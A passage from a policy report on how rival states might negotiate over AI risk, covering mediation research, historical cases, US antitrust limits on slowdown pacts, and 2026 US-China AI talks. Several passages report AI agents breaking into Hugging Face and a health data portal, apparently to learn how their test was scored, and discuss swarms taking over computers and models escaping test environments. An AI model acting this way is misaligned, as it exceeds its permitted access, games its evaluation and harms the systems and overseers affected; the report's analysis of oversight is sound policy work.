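A and B may therefore need different messengers for different messages. An ally of A is best placed to tell A that B really will leave the talks. Someone who would suffer if either side cheated should vouch for both.

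### What the record of mediated crises shows

Most of the statistical work uses the International Crisis Behavior data, which cover 434 crises from 1918 to 2001. Fey and Ramsay cite a count in which 30 percent of crises from 1918 to 1996 were mediated.

*Mediating International Crises* (Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues, 2003) found that mediated crises ended in agreement more often than unmediated ones and tended towards a lasting reduction in tension. In simulated negotiations with human subjects, mediation was again associated with more agreements, as well as shorter crises and more satisfied parties. Mediators who used pressure did better than those who only helped the parties communicate. Kydd cites a finding that governments and rebels in civil wars are 39 percent more likely to bargain successfully with a mediator than on their own.

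Deals made under pressure may not last as well. *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Quinn and colleagues, 2006) compared mediation styles in crises from 1918 to 2001. Manipulation had the strongest effect on whether the parties signed a formal agreement and whether the crisis eased, but facilitation did most to improve the prospects of a lasting reduction in tension. *Agreement without peace?* (Beardsley, 2008), which covered crises from the same period, found that mediation helps the parties settle in the short run but can leave them with a less durable agreement than they would have reached alone. The mediator's inducements hold the deal together, but they fade as the mediator's influence wanes and the parties' demands change.

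*Using the Right Tool for the Job* (Beardsley, 2013) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that mediators reserve heavy pressure for stopping mass bloodshed and use a lighter touch when a lasting settlement matters most. Rwanda is its grimmest case. Outside powers pushed hard for the 1993 Arusha Accords and promised peacekeepers to guarantee them. The force arrived late and weaker than expected, the accords failed, and extremists who had been left out of the talks carried out the genocide of 1994. In the Indonesian province of Aceh in 2005, the former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari had no threats or rewards to use, yet he helped the two sides write an agreement that turned a rebel movement into a political party. The government's military gains and the tsunami of December 2004 had already made both sides readier to settle.

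Mediators aren't assigned to crises at random, so none of these comparisons is a clean experiment. *Politics by Means Other than War* (Beardsley 2006) found, in two collections of disputes, that mediation tended to occur when the bargaining problems were manageable enough for success to be likely, or when a party wanted talks for devious reasons such as playing for time. This contradicts the common assumption that mediators are mostly called to hard cases, a pattern that would make mediation look less effective than it is. When the problems in mediated disputes were less manageable, the parties preferred the mediators with the most potential to be effective.

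That last preference could partly explain why deals brokered by forceful mediators tend not to last. Suppose deals last in 70 percent of easy cases and 40 percent of hard ones, whatever the mediator does. A gentle mediator with 80 easy cases and 20 hard ones would see 64 percent of its deals last. A forceful one with the reverse mix would see only 46 percent last, even though its methods did no harm. Still, it is also plausible that deals fail because inducements fade, and A and B should be wary of any deal that depends on a third country continuing to pay for it.

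### One text at Camp David

In September 1978 President Carter brought Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, and Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, to Camp David. Israel had occupied Egypt's Sinai peninsula since 1967. Sadat opened with a demanding proposal, but also privately gave Carter a list of concessions he was willing to make. The first joint meetings went so badly that Carter stopped negotiating with the two leaders together and went back and forth between them.

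On the sixth day at Camp David, the American team showed the Israelis its own draft. It revised the text after hearing their objections and took it to the Egyptians the next day. From then on, everyone worked on the American text. Neither side had to accept or defend a draft. They only had to explain what was wrong with it, and the Americans did all the rewriting. Roger Fisher and William Ury, who later made the method famous in their book *Getting to Yes*, counted about 23 drafts in 13 days.

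Drafting alone did not settle every dispute. Begin had sworn not to give up the Israeli settlements in Sinai, so he agreed to let his parliament decide, and it voted later that month to remove them. The United States promised to help build air bases in Israel to replace those in Sinai. The parties could not agree on Jerusalem, so each government set out its position in a separate letter. When Sadat packed his bags on the eleventh day, Carter warned him that leaving would damage Egypt's relations with the United States.

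The leaders signed two framework agreements on 17 September, and Egypt and Israel made peace the following March. That peace has lasted, but the inducements to keep it have also continued, with large amounts of American aid to both countries and an international force in Sinai. The other framework, on Palestinian self-government, achieved little. The signed text did not settle whether Begin had promised to freeze new settlements in the West Bank for as long as the talks on self-government lasted, as Carter believed, or for three months, as Begin maintained.

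People often give Carter's method more credit than it probably deserves. Beardsley's 2006 study notes that Egypt and Israel had learned from five wars how damaging continued conflict would be, that Sadat had already taken the risk of visiting Jerusalem in 1977, and that both leaders needed to stay on good terms with Washington. A single text won't make A and B want a deal, though it may help them find one once they do.

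### Algeria and the escrow account

Algeria mediated between the United States and Iran when the two governments would not meet directly. Iranian militants had seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979 and still held 52 Americans a year later. The United States had frozen about $12 billion of Iranian assets. In November 1980, Iran's parliament set out its conditions for releasing the hostages. Both governments then agreed to work through Algeria, which had revolutionary credentials and already looked after Iran's interests in Washington.

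Warren Christopher, the US deputy secretary of state, took his government's reply to Algiers. Algerian diplomats questioned him about it, carried it to Tehran, and explained what an American president could legally do. They returned with Iran's objections, and the exchange continued for weeks. In December Iran asked for about $24 billion in deposits and guarantees. The United States refused, and in January Iran settled for much less. Iran would not sign a joint document with the United States, so on 19 January 1981 Algeria issued the terms as its own declarations, and each government accepted them separately.

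The commitment problem remained. Iran would not release the hostages before it saw the money, and the United States would not hand over the money before it saw the hostages. The parties solved this with an escrow account, in which a third party holds property until an agreed condition is met:

1. The United States transferred almost $8 billion of Iranian assets to an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank.
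2. Once the money was there, Iran let the hostages fly out, on 20 January.
3. Algeria certified that all 52 had left Iran.
4. Algeria's central bank then released the money. About $3.7 billion repaid loans from American and other banks, $1.4 billion stayed in escrow for disputed bank claims, and Iran received about $2.9 billion.

Other claims went to a tribunal in The Hague with nine members, three appointed by each government and three from other countries. Iran had to keep a separate account topped up so that Americans who won their cases would get paid.

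Escrow suited this exchange because money can sit in an account without losing its value, and anyone could see whether the hostages had left. A could put a payment or a set of chip export licences in escrow while B completed its side of a step. A could not do this with a training method, because B cannot unlearn something it has seen. Certification would also be harder, because confirming that B has stopped a training run will take a good deal of expertise, whereas Algeria needed none to confirm that 52 hostages had boarded a plane.

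### Who could do these jobs for AI

| Candidate | Access | Competence | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small states such as Switzerland, Singapore or Qatar | Good with officials, none inside the labs | Strong in diplomacy, mostly limited on frontier AI | Depends on their ties to each side |
| UN bodies | Open to every government, with no right to enter a lab | Respected scientists, but little capacity to test models | Better in Beijing than in Washington |
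| AI safety institutes | Early access to some models, by agreement with developers | Strong | Each belongs to a government |
| Independent evaluators | Depends on the permission of each developer | Strong | Doubtful for the rival of their home country |

Singapore and Qatar signed the American-led supply chain declaration, which Beijing resents. If Kydd's first model is right, this could help them carry a warning to Washington, though it would make them less credible in Beijing. Pakistan might be more useful for messages to Beijing. It helped to arrange Henry Kissinger's secret trip to China in 1971, and it is now a founding member of China's AI organisation. Switzerland belongs to no alliance and is not on the published lists of the declaration's signatories, but under Kydd's models neutrality alone is not a good enough reason to choose it. It would help if the Swiss had their own reasons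 to dislike a deal that either side could exploit.

The UN's scientific panel could supply definitions and summaries of evidence, but American objections make it a poor choice for any role closer to the negotiations. The safety institutes know how to test models, and several countries already have one. But they are government bodies, so a rival is unlikely to let the other side's institute work alone.

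Independent evaluators can help explain why an AI incident happened, as well as what happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The next month, METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, published its own investigation alongside OpenAI's report. METR examined how the agents had behaved and worked together, and concluded that they seemed mainly to be after information on how their test was scored. After such an attack, a rival government would want to know why the agents did it. METR left it to others to decide what should follow.

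The case was easy in some respects because the victim had already made the attack public and OpenAI had reason to cooperate. A government that suspected its rival of a secret training run might have neither advantage. An evaluator embedded in the company with standing access would depend less on what the company chose to hand over afterward.

Beijing would also have to decide how much to trust an American nonprofit's report on an American company. It could probably accept a damaging report more readily than a reassuring one, because advice that goes against an adviser's known bias is more informative. Washington would have the same problem with a Chinese evaluator. A joint team might therefore work better for State A and State B than any existing body. Each side would name some of the evaluators and third countries would name the rest, as with the tribunal in The Hague. A separate mediator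 would handle the terms.

### The mediator's mandate

A and B should settle the mediator's terms of employment in writing before anyone starts to draft. The two governments might work through this checklist:

- Confidentiality. The mediator keeps each side's private limits secret, even from its own government if it is a diplomat. The only exception, which both sides define beforehand, is news of an immediate danger. The technical body needs the opposite rule, under which both governments receive the same findings at the same time.
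- Right to propose texts. The mediator may put forward a draft without asking permission, and only the mediator may change it. No draft binds anyone until both sides accept the whole. Before they sign, each initials a list of spoken promises, so that nobody has to argue later about what was said late at night.
- Funding. Both sides, or a group of third countries, pay a fixed amount that doesn't depend on reaching a deal. The money should cover several years after signature. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *It ain't over 'til it's over* reports a common criticism that mediators get a deal and get out, leaving others to carry it through.
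- Removal. Either government can dismiss the mediator, who cannot do much without the consent of both. Removing the head of the technical body should take both governments, or the side with something to hide will use its veto. The parties should also review the mediator's warnings as well as its assurances. In Kydd's repeated game a mediator loses its job only by vouching for a cheat, so one that is anxious to keep its post can play safe by vouching for nobody.

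## Talks between rival companies under competition law

A mediator can help State A and State B agree on a pause, but A's government can deliver one only if its three developers slow down. If A is the United States, the developers may well break the law against cartels if they agree on a slower pace among themselves and let the government offer the result to B.

### Why a slowdown pact can look like a cartel

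Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American competition statute of 1890, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade, so courts strike down only unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement, including price fixing and deals between competitors to limit output, are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without hearing any justification.

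As Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, companies that pause together are promising each other that they will hold products back. If a court treated that promise as a limit on output, the companies would lose the case. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to. Executives can also go to prison for up to ten years, though prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for secret cartels.

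Even if a court agreed to hear a justification, it might not accept safety as a valid one. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defense as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, because Congress had already decided that competition gives better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more receptive to AI developers, since the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside the deal. But a company's lawyers must decide whether to spend years in court testing that argument.

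The developers could also cite a 1984 Supreme Court case about televised college football, though an argument based on it looks weak. The Court applied the rule of reason to the National Collegiate Athletic Association's limit on the number of televised games, because a sports league cannot exist without some common rules. Developers might argue that nobody can supply safe frontier AI without common rules either. But the association still lost, and AI companies plainly can sell models without a pact.

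The legal risk of a pause depends on how the companies arrange it. Felstead examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers hear of the failure and pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If all of them sign a pausing agreement, the risk is high. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. That is easier to defend than a joint agreement, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

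Felstead says that the commitments, notification, verification and penalties for defection that make a pause effective also prove that an agreement exists. In the game between A and B, the prospect of detection and a response made restraint worthwhile for a side that would otherwise race. Companies that wrote the same mechanism into a contract would give a plaintiff evidence of an agreement.

Moving the talks abroad would not help much. The European Union bans agreements that limit "technical development", and in 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million under that rule. They had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the scheme. China's Anti-Monopoly Law also prohibits agreements among competitors to restrict new technology, although it allows exemptions in the public interest. B's two developers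 could therefore face a similar problem.

### The September proposal and the lawsuit

In July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A letter like this carries little antitrust risk because employees who ask for a slower pace do not control what their companies produce, but statements by chief executives are riskier.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) linked to the letter and proposed three steps. He argued for acting now because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, as it increasingly helped to build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had just attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent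 it making models safer.

Amodei's first step is for every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. He compares them to bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones.

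In the essay, only Anthropic made a commitment, and only to the first step, bringing in evaluators. That step is the easiest to defend in court because it does not require a deal with a competitor. The second step raises antitrust problems. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, Amodei suggested that companies might limit training compute, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. He acknowledged that some of this would need government mediation or an antitrust waiver.

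Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX endorsed the call the same day. OpenAI had sounded warier in June, when it said that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI innovation (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). After Amodei's essay, OpenAI also committed to embedded evaluators.

Six days after the essay appeared, four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in a federal court in California. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes their claim that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs want treble damages and an injunction. They do not say the safety fears are fake, and they have no leaked emails. They allege that the companies reached the agreement entirely in public.

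The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other companies' statements as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that asking for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

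An agreement can be illegal even if it is neither secret nor written. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked each to impose minimum ticket prices. They went along with it, and the Supreme Court inferred a conspiracy. However, *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) requires plaintiffs to offer more than similar behavior by competitors.

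The plaintiffs' case is probably weakest on what the companies allegedly agreed to do. Inviting evaluators in does not restrict output, and agreeing that AI should advance more slowly does not set a limit on anyone. The companies' several weeks of joint work could matter more, depending on what they discussed. When Stan described the case, it was two days old and the claims were untested.

Developers can also get sued for not slowing down. A Bulgarian article, *Страх от загуба на контрол*, mentions another lawsuit that seeks to stop AI development at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX.

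### Whether companies need an exemption

Existing law already allows some safety cooperation. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, said in a joint statement that companies could generally share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law, because the details of an attack are usually technical and reveal little about prices or business plans. In 2015 Congress added an exemption for sharing threat indicators. The exemption has an expiry date, which Congress has since extended, so companies should check that it is still in force.

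AI developers already use some of this freedom. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information on threats and vulnerabilities. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to "collectively slow capability development" with one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timeline. The second carries much less legal risk. Companies may also lobby together, because the courts protect joint requests to government, even for laws that would reduce competition.

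This freedom is enough for companies to learn about a danger together, but probably not for them to agree to slow down. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason, and partners who notify the government face only single damages. But the Act's definition of joint research generally excludes agreements that restrict a member's other research, as a pacing pact would.

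A less familiar option is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies to meet a threat to national defense. Companies that follow these agreements gain a defense against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. The government used this power for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. It is unclear whether the power covers agreements to slow AI research, and a government determined to win an AI race would be unlikely to use it that way.

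Critics of a broad exemption fear that it would shelter a cartel, and they can point to a case against American carmakers. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the companies of using a joint research program on exhaust pollution to delay the technology the program was supposed to develop. Among other things, it alleged that they had agreed to install new devices only on a date acceptable to all. The companies settled without admitting guilt and promised to stop. AI companies that slowed down together could likewise save money on research and keep old models on sale for longer, whatever their original motives.

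Felstead wants a narrow mechanism for safety and opposes a general exemption. He would like the Justice Department and the FTC, which are reviewing their guidance on cooperation between competitors, to explain when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason. Better still, Congress could require developers to stop when their models cross specified capability thresholds. Most of the antitrust problem would then disappear, because developers would be obeying a law rather than conspiring.

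For talks with State B, a legal duty also seems better than an exemption. An exemption would let A's developers choose their own limit and drop it later, whereas under a legal duty A's government would set the limit and could make B a promise about it. However, a legislature may need years to pass such a law, and AI companies release new models every few months.

### What Anthropic did without its rivals

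Amodei moved toward legislation in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable but proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them in detail:

1. Developers would assess risks when they begin training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before a public release. They would disclose serious incidents.
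2. A government body or an approved third party would test and audit models, and the authorities could block those that pose unacceptable risks.
3. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.
4. Developers would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and a regulator could extend the wait.
5. Models that reach certain capability levels would have to meet matching safety and security standards. Otherwise the authorities could stop their training or deployment.

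The fourth principle is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without human involvement. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor. If each generation needed the previous one's help, a wait of 60 to 90 days would limit a developer to between four and six generations a year. That limit might have little effect at today's pace, but it would slow developers more as automation shortened the rest of the cycle. A developer could still use older models during the wait, so the wait would only partly limit the process.

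Anthropic is trying out a shorter wait of 14 days, during which its researchers may use a new model only for safety and security work. On its own, that wait would still allow up to 26 generations a year. Anthropic can lawfully adopt the wait for itself, and Congress could require it of everyone, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would risk a lawsuit if they agreed on it among themselves.

Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, is moving more than 100 others, and now requires a tightly restricted computing cluster for its most sensitive models. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, Anthropic has put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. It had released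 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November. None of these measures binds Anthropic's rivals. Amodei called the training delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

The embedded evaluators have started work at Anthropic, but their access may fall short of what was originally promised. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, says that developers have not given evaluators fully employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also considers the proposed audits too weak unless someone explains how they will be enforced. He argues that a company could meet a requirement for risk reports in form only, and Anthropic already has one safety framework written to comply with a California law and another for its own use.

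Others doubt Anthropic's motives. When the company raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going "full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). The six-week delay is partial evidence against his view, since Anthropic accepted it before its rivals had to. But the company also listed its shares on Nasdaq in November, and rules that required expensive audits could protect it from smaller competitors. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam made that objection and added that Amodei doesn't say how to keep the regulator honest. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says that the proposals met with a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

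Le Pogam and Mowshowitz want nearly opposite things from a regulator, but both have reason to ask who chooses the auditors and who can overrule them. Anthropic's motives matter a great deal while compliance is voluntary, and less once a public body makes those decisions.

### The White House accord

The White House has started with companies' internal controls and has not addressed the pace of AI development. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company should monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, give an internal team the power to check those controls,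 hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight. The signatories say that it may later make sense to write these steps into law.

Under the accord, each company mostly promises to oversee its own models. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common government-appointed auditor and no single way of testing models. The controls raise few antitrust concerns because they do not require any company to slow down.

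On 3 December, officials met the signatories to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor. It should also announce a process for putting its internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. Its board committee is also to review compliance by then, though the companies only "will aim" to hold that meeting.

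These dates make it easier to see who has fallen behind, but the accord remains unenforceable. An auditor hired in December will need time to find anything, and B would learn only what the companies or the White House chose to publish about A's models.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Official encouragement does not exempt these meetings from competition law, even though the FTC's chairman jointly heads the task force that oversees the accord, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. In 1940, oil companies accused of propping up prices argued that government officials had known of their program and approved it. The Supreme Court ruled that tacit approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had specified how to obtain it. AI companies that moved from discussing safety standards to discussing release schedules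 could not count on the task force to protect them either.

### A procedure for lawful talks

Suppose A's three developers want to know whether their newest models can break out of a closed test environment. They should write down that question, a date by which the talks will end, and a list of forbidden subjects, including prices, customers, chip purchases, training schedules and launch dates. A vague purpose such as "responsible progress" would make it hard to tell when the conversation had gone too far.

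The companies then send the plan to the Justice Department before the first meeting. Under its business review procedure, the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, and the FTC can give advisory opinions. An answer may take months, and a favorable one does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. But it makes a federal lawsuit unlikely, and the companies can show a court that they described their plans honestly. If the project qualifies as joint research, they should notify both agencies so that they face single rather than triple damages.

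The meetings should include safety researchers and exclude people who set prices or release dates. An antitrust lawyer should circulate the agenda beforehand, keep minutes and be able to stop the discussion. The same rules should apply at dinner, where competitors are more likely to discuss when their next models will be ready.

The developers should send their results to an independent body instead of to one another. Airlines in the United States similarly give flight data and safety reports to a system run by the nonprofit MITRE, which looks for hazards across the industry without showing one airline another's records. With only three developers, removing names may not hide much. If the body reported that one model had escaped, the other two developers would each know it was not theirs. The body should therefore report which weaknesses to look for, but not how many models have them.

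All three developers receive the findings at the same time and then decide separately what to do. Each writes down its own reasons and does not ask what the others plan. One may postpone a release while another adds a safeguard and carries on. This procedure does not guarantee a common pause, and a company that fears falling behind may do too little. If the findings suggest that everyone should slow down, the developers can take them to the government together and ask for a binding rule.

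Any developer that meets published technical criteria should be able to join, including small companies and those that release open-weight models. This partly answers Le Pogam, and there is also a legal reason for it. In the early 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of an influential safety code. A plastic conduit maker sued, and the Supreme Court refused to treat the steel companies' campaign as protected lobbying. A common AI test could similarly shut out competitors if only the largest developers could afford to pass it.

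The table sorts possible agenda items by risk under American law. The ratings are rough, and details could change them.

| Agenda item | Legal risk | What drives the risk | Safer way to handle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing the signature of an attack | Low | Mostly technical, if it reveals no business plans | Remove customer names and details of unreleased models |
| Asking Congress for a waiting period | Low | Joint lobbying is protected, but acting on the proposal together is not | Keep each company's current plans out of the discussion |
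| Designing a common test | Low to moderate | The test could exclude competitors or reveal unreleased models | Let an independent body run it and publish the method |
| Giving one auditor power to pause everyone | Moderate to high | One company's failed test would stop the others' work | Let the auditor report and each company decide |
| Agreeing on a joint release date | Very high | Competitors would be controlling when customers get new products | Drop it, or ask a regulator with legal authority to set a date |

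An agenda item can also become riskier during a meeting. Suppose the three developers are designing a common test, and one offers to hold back its next model until the test is ready if the others do the same. The lawyer should stop the meeting, even though the offer may be sensible and is close to what A's government would like to promise B. The lawyer should then record that nobody accepted and suggest that the developers ask the government to require the delay.

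## Opening the talks: first items and the United States–China case

Before A's government slows its developers with a binding rule, it will want to know what B would do. Finding out requires talks, which governments often put off for years even when both would gain from them. When they do meet, they need a first item that neither will regret.

### When rivals become willing to talk

The political scientist William Zartman used the idea of ripeness to explain when rivals start to negotiate seriously. In his account, they do so when both are caught in a "mutually hurting stalemate," in which neither believes it can win by escalating and the deadlock is painful for both. A recent or narrowly avoided catastrophe often makes leaders see this. They must also sense that they could negotiate a way out and that the other side wants to look for one too, though they don't need a particular solution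 in mind.

Critics object that analysts recognise ripeness only afterwards, by whether the talks succeeded. Zartman replied that ripeness is necessary for serious talks but doesn't guarantee success, and that observers can look for it beforehand in what officials say about the harm the conflict is doing to their side and their chances of winning. This only partly answers the objection, because leaders who are still bargaining will hide how much harm a conflict is doing.

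By Zartman's test, the AI race itself does not look ripe, because neither government thinks it is stuck. Trump said on 20 November 2026 that the United States was first and China second, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). VOA quoted Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, as saying that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

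Rivals can be ready to talk about accidents long before they are ready to talk about slowing AI development, because accidents are already doing harm. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Australia reported that another OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

### What makes a good first item

A good first item deals with a danger that both sides already fear and exposes few secrets. It should not shift the balance of power, since a side that expects to end up weaker has reason to worry about the next round. It should also show results within months, before an election or a scandal changes the political mood in either country. The ratings below are rough.

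| Candidate | Shared danger | Secrets exposed | Effect on relative power | Time to show results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | An accident that looks like an attack | Few, if notices omit how the model works | Very small | Months |
| Exchange of testing methods | Release of a model nobody knew was dangerous | Some, because tests reveal what developers can measure | Small, probably in the follower's favour | Months |
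| Statement on human control of nuclear weapons | Accidental nuclear war | None | None | Immediate, but hard to check |
| Joint pause in training | Loss of control over AI | Many, because each side needs to inspect | Large | Probably years |

The United States and China have tried or discussed the first three.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement. Washington called the talks "candid and constructive" and said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. In its own account, Beijing also called the talks constructive but protested against American restrictions on its AI industry, because it was worried about obtaining the means to build AI. No second round took place before President Biden left office.

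In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and, in the White House's words, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the official Chinese summary made the same point. The two governments have not used such similar wording on AI risk since. But the statement set up no further talks, and it probably required little change from either government, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine launch nuclear weapons.

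Trump and Xi restarted the process in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry confirmed the following week that the governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that both claimed to have agreed on stability but meant different things by it, with Washington presenting a set of deals and Beijing a doctrine.

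The officials who handle trade then took on the detailed work. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng to set up the dialogue, and that Bessent focused on an incident channel in meetings the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. This put AI on the agenda of meetings that were going to happen anyway. But finance officials don't run AI labs or command armies, so others would have to carry out whatever they agreed.

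At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*. Trump put "super intelligence" on the agenda but was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The governments published their results separately, and the table compares the two versions. The American version is the White House fact sheet of 25 September, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese version is the list in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), dated 26 September.

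| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement on the list |

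The two names could cause disagreement later if American officials came to use "super intelligence" only for the most powerful models. An accident with an ordinary AI agent might then count as an incident in Beijing but not in Washington. Neither government defined an incident, and Berkowitz noted that it was also unclear what notice each would have to give the other. The Chinese list ended with a separate promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

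On 10 November Bessent added a second item, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and three accounts of what they decided about AI have come out:

- Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The next day he announced the "joint guardrails", explaining that super intelligence "may be too super".
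- Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi had called on the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The passage, which Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carried, has no military clause, and it describes what Xi urged rather than what the two leaders agreed.

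At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump also repeated his opposition to "globalist regulation". He may have been consistent, since he could reject rules from an international body but accept rules that he and Xi make. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor quoted in Global Times, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

Bessent's descriptions of the rule differ in scope. In the same interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A rule covering any military decision could forbid a drone from choosing its own targets, but under a rule covering only the launch of major operations, a general could order the attack and leave the targets to the drones.

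Beijing does not appear to have confirmed the military clause. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included it, so the public evidence for it comes from the American side. The leaders may well have agreed on it aloud, or Bessent may have given a military meaning to Xi's broader remark about human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that by late November neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

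The lack of a text is more noticeable because Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed to a written declaration in Shenzhen on the same day, reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. A and B could avoid such confusion by agreeing on one short text in both languages before either leader talks to the press.

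### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

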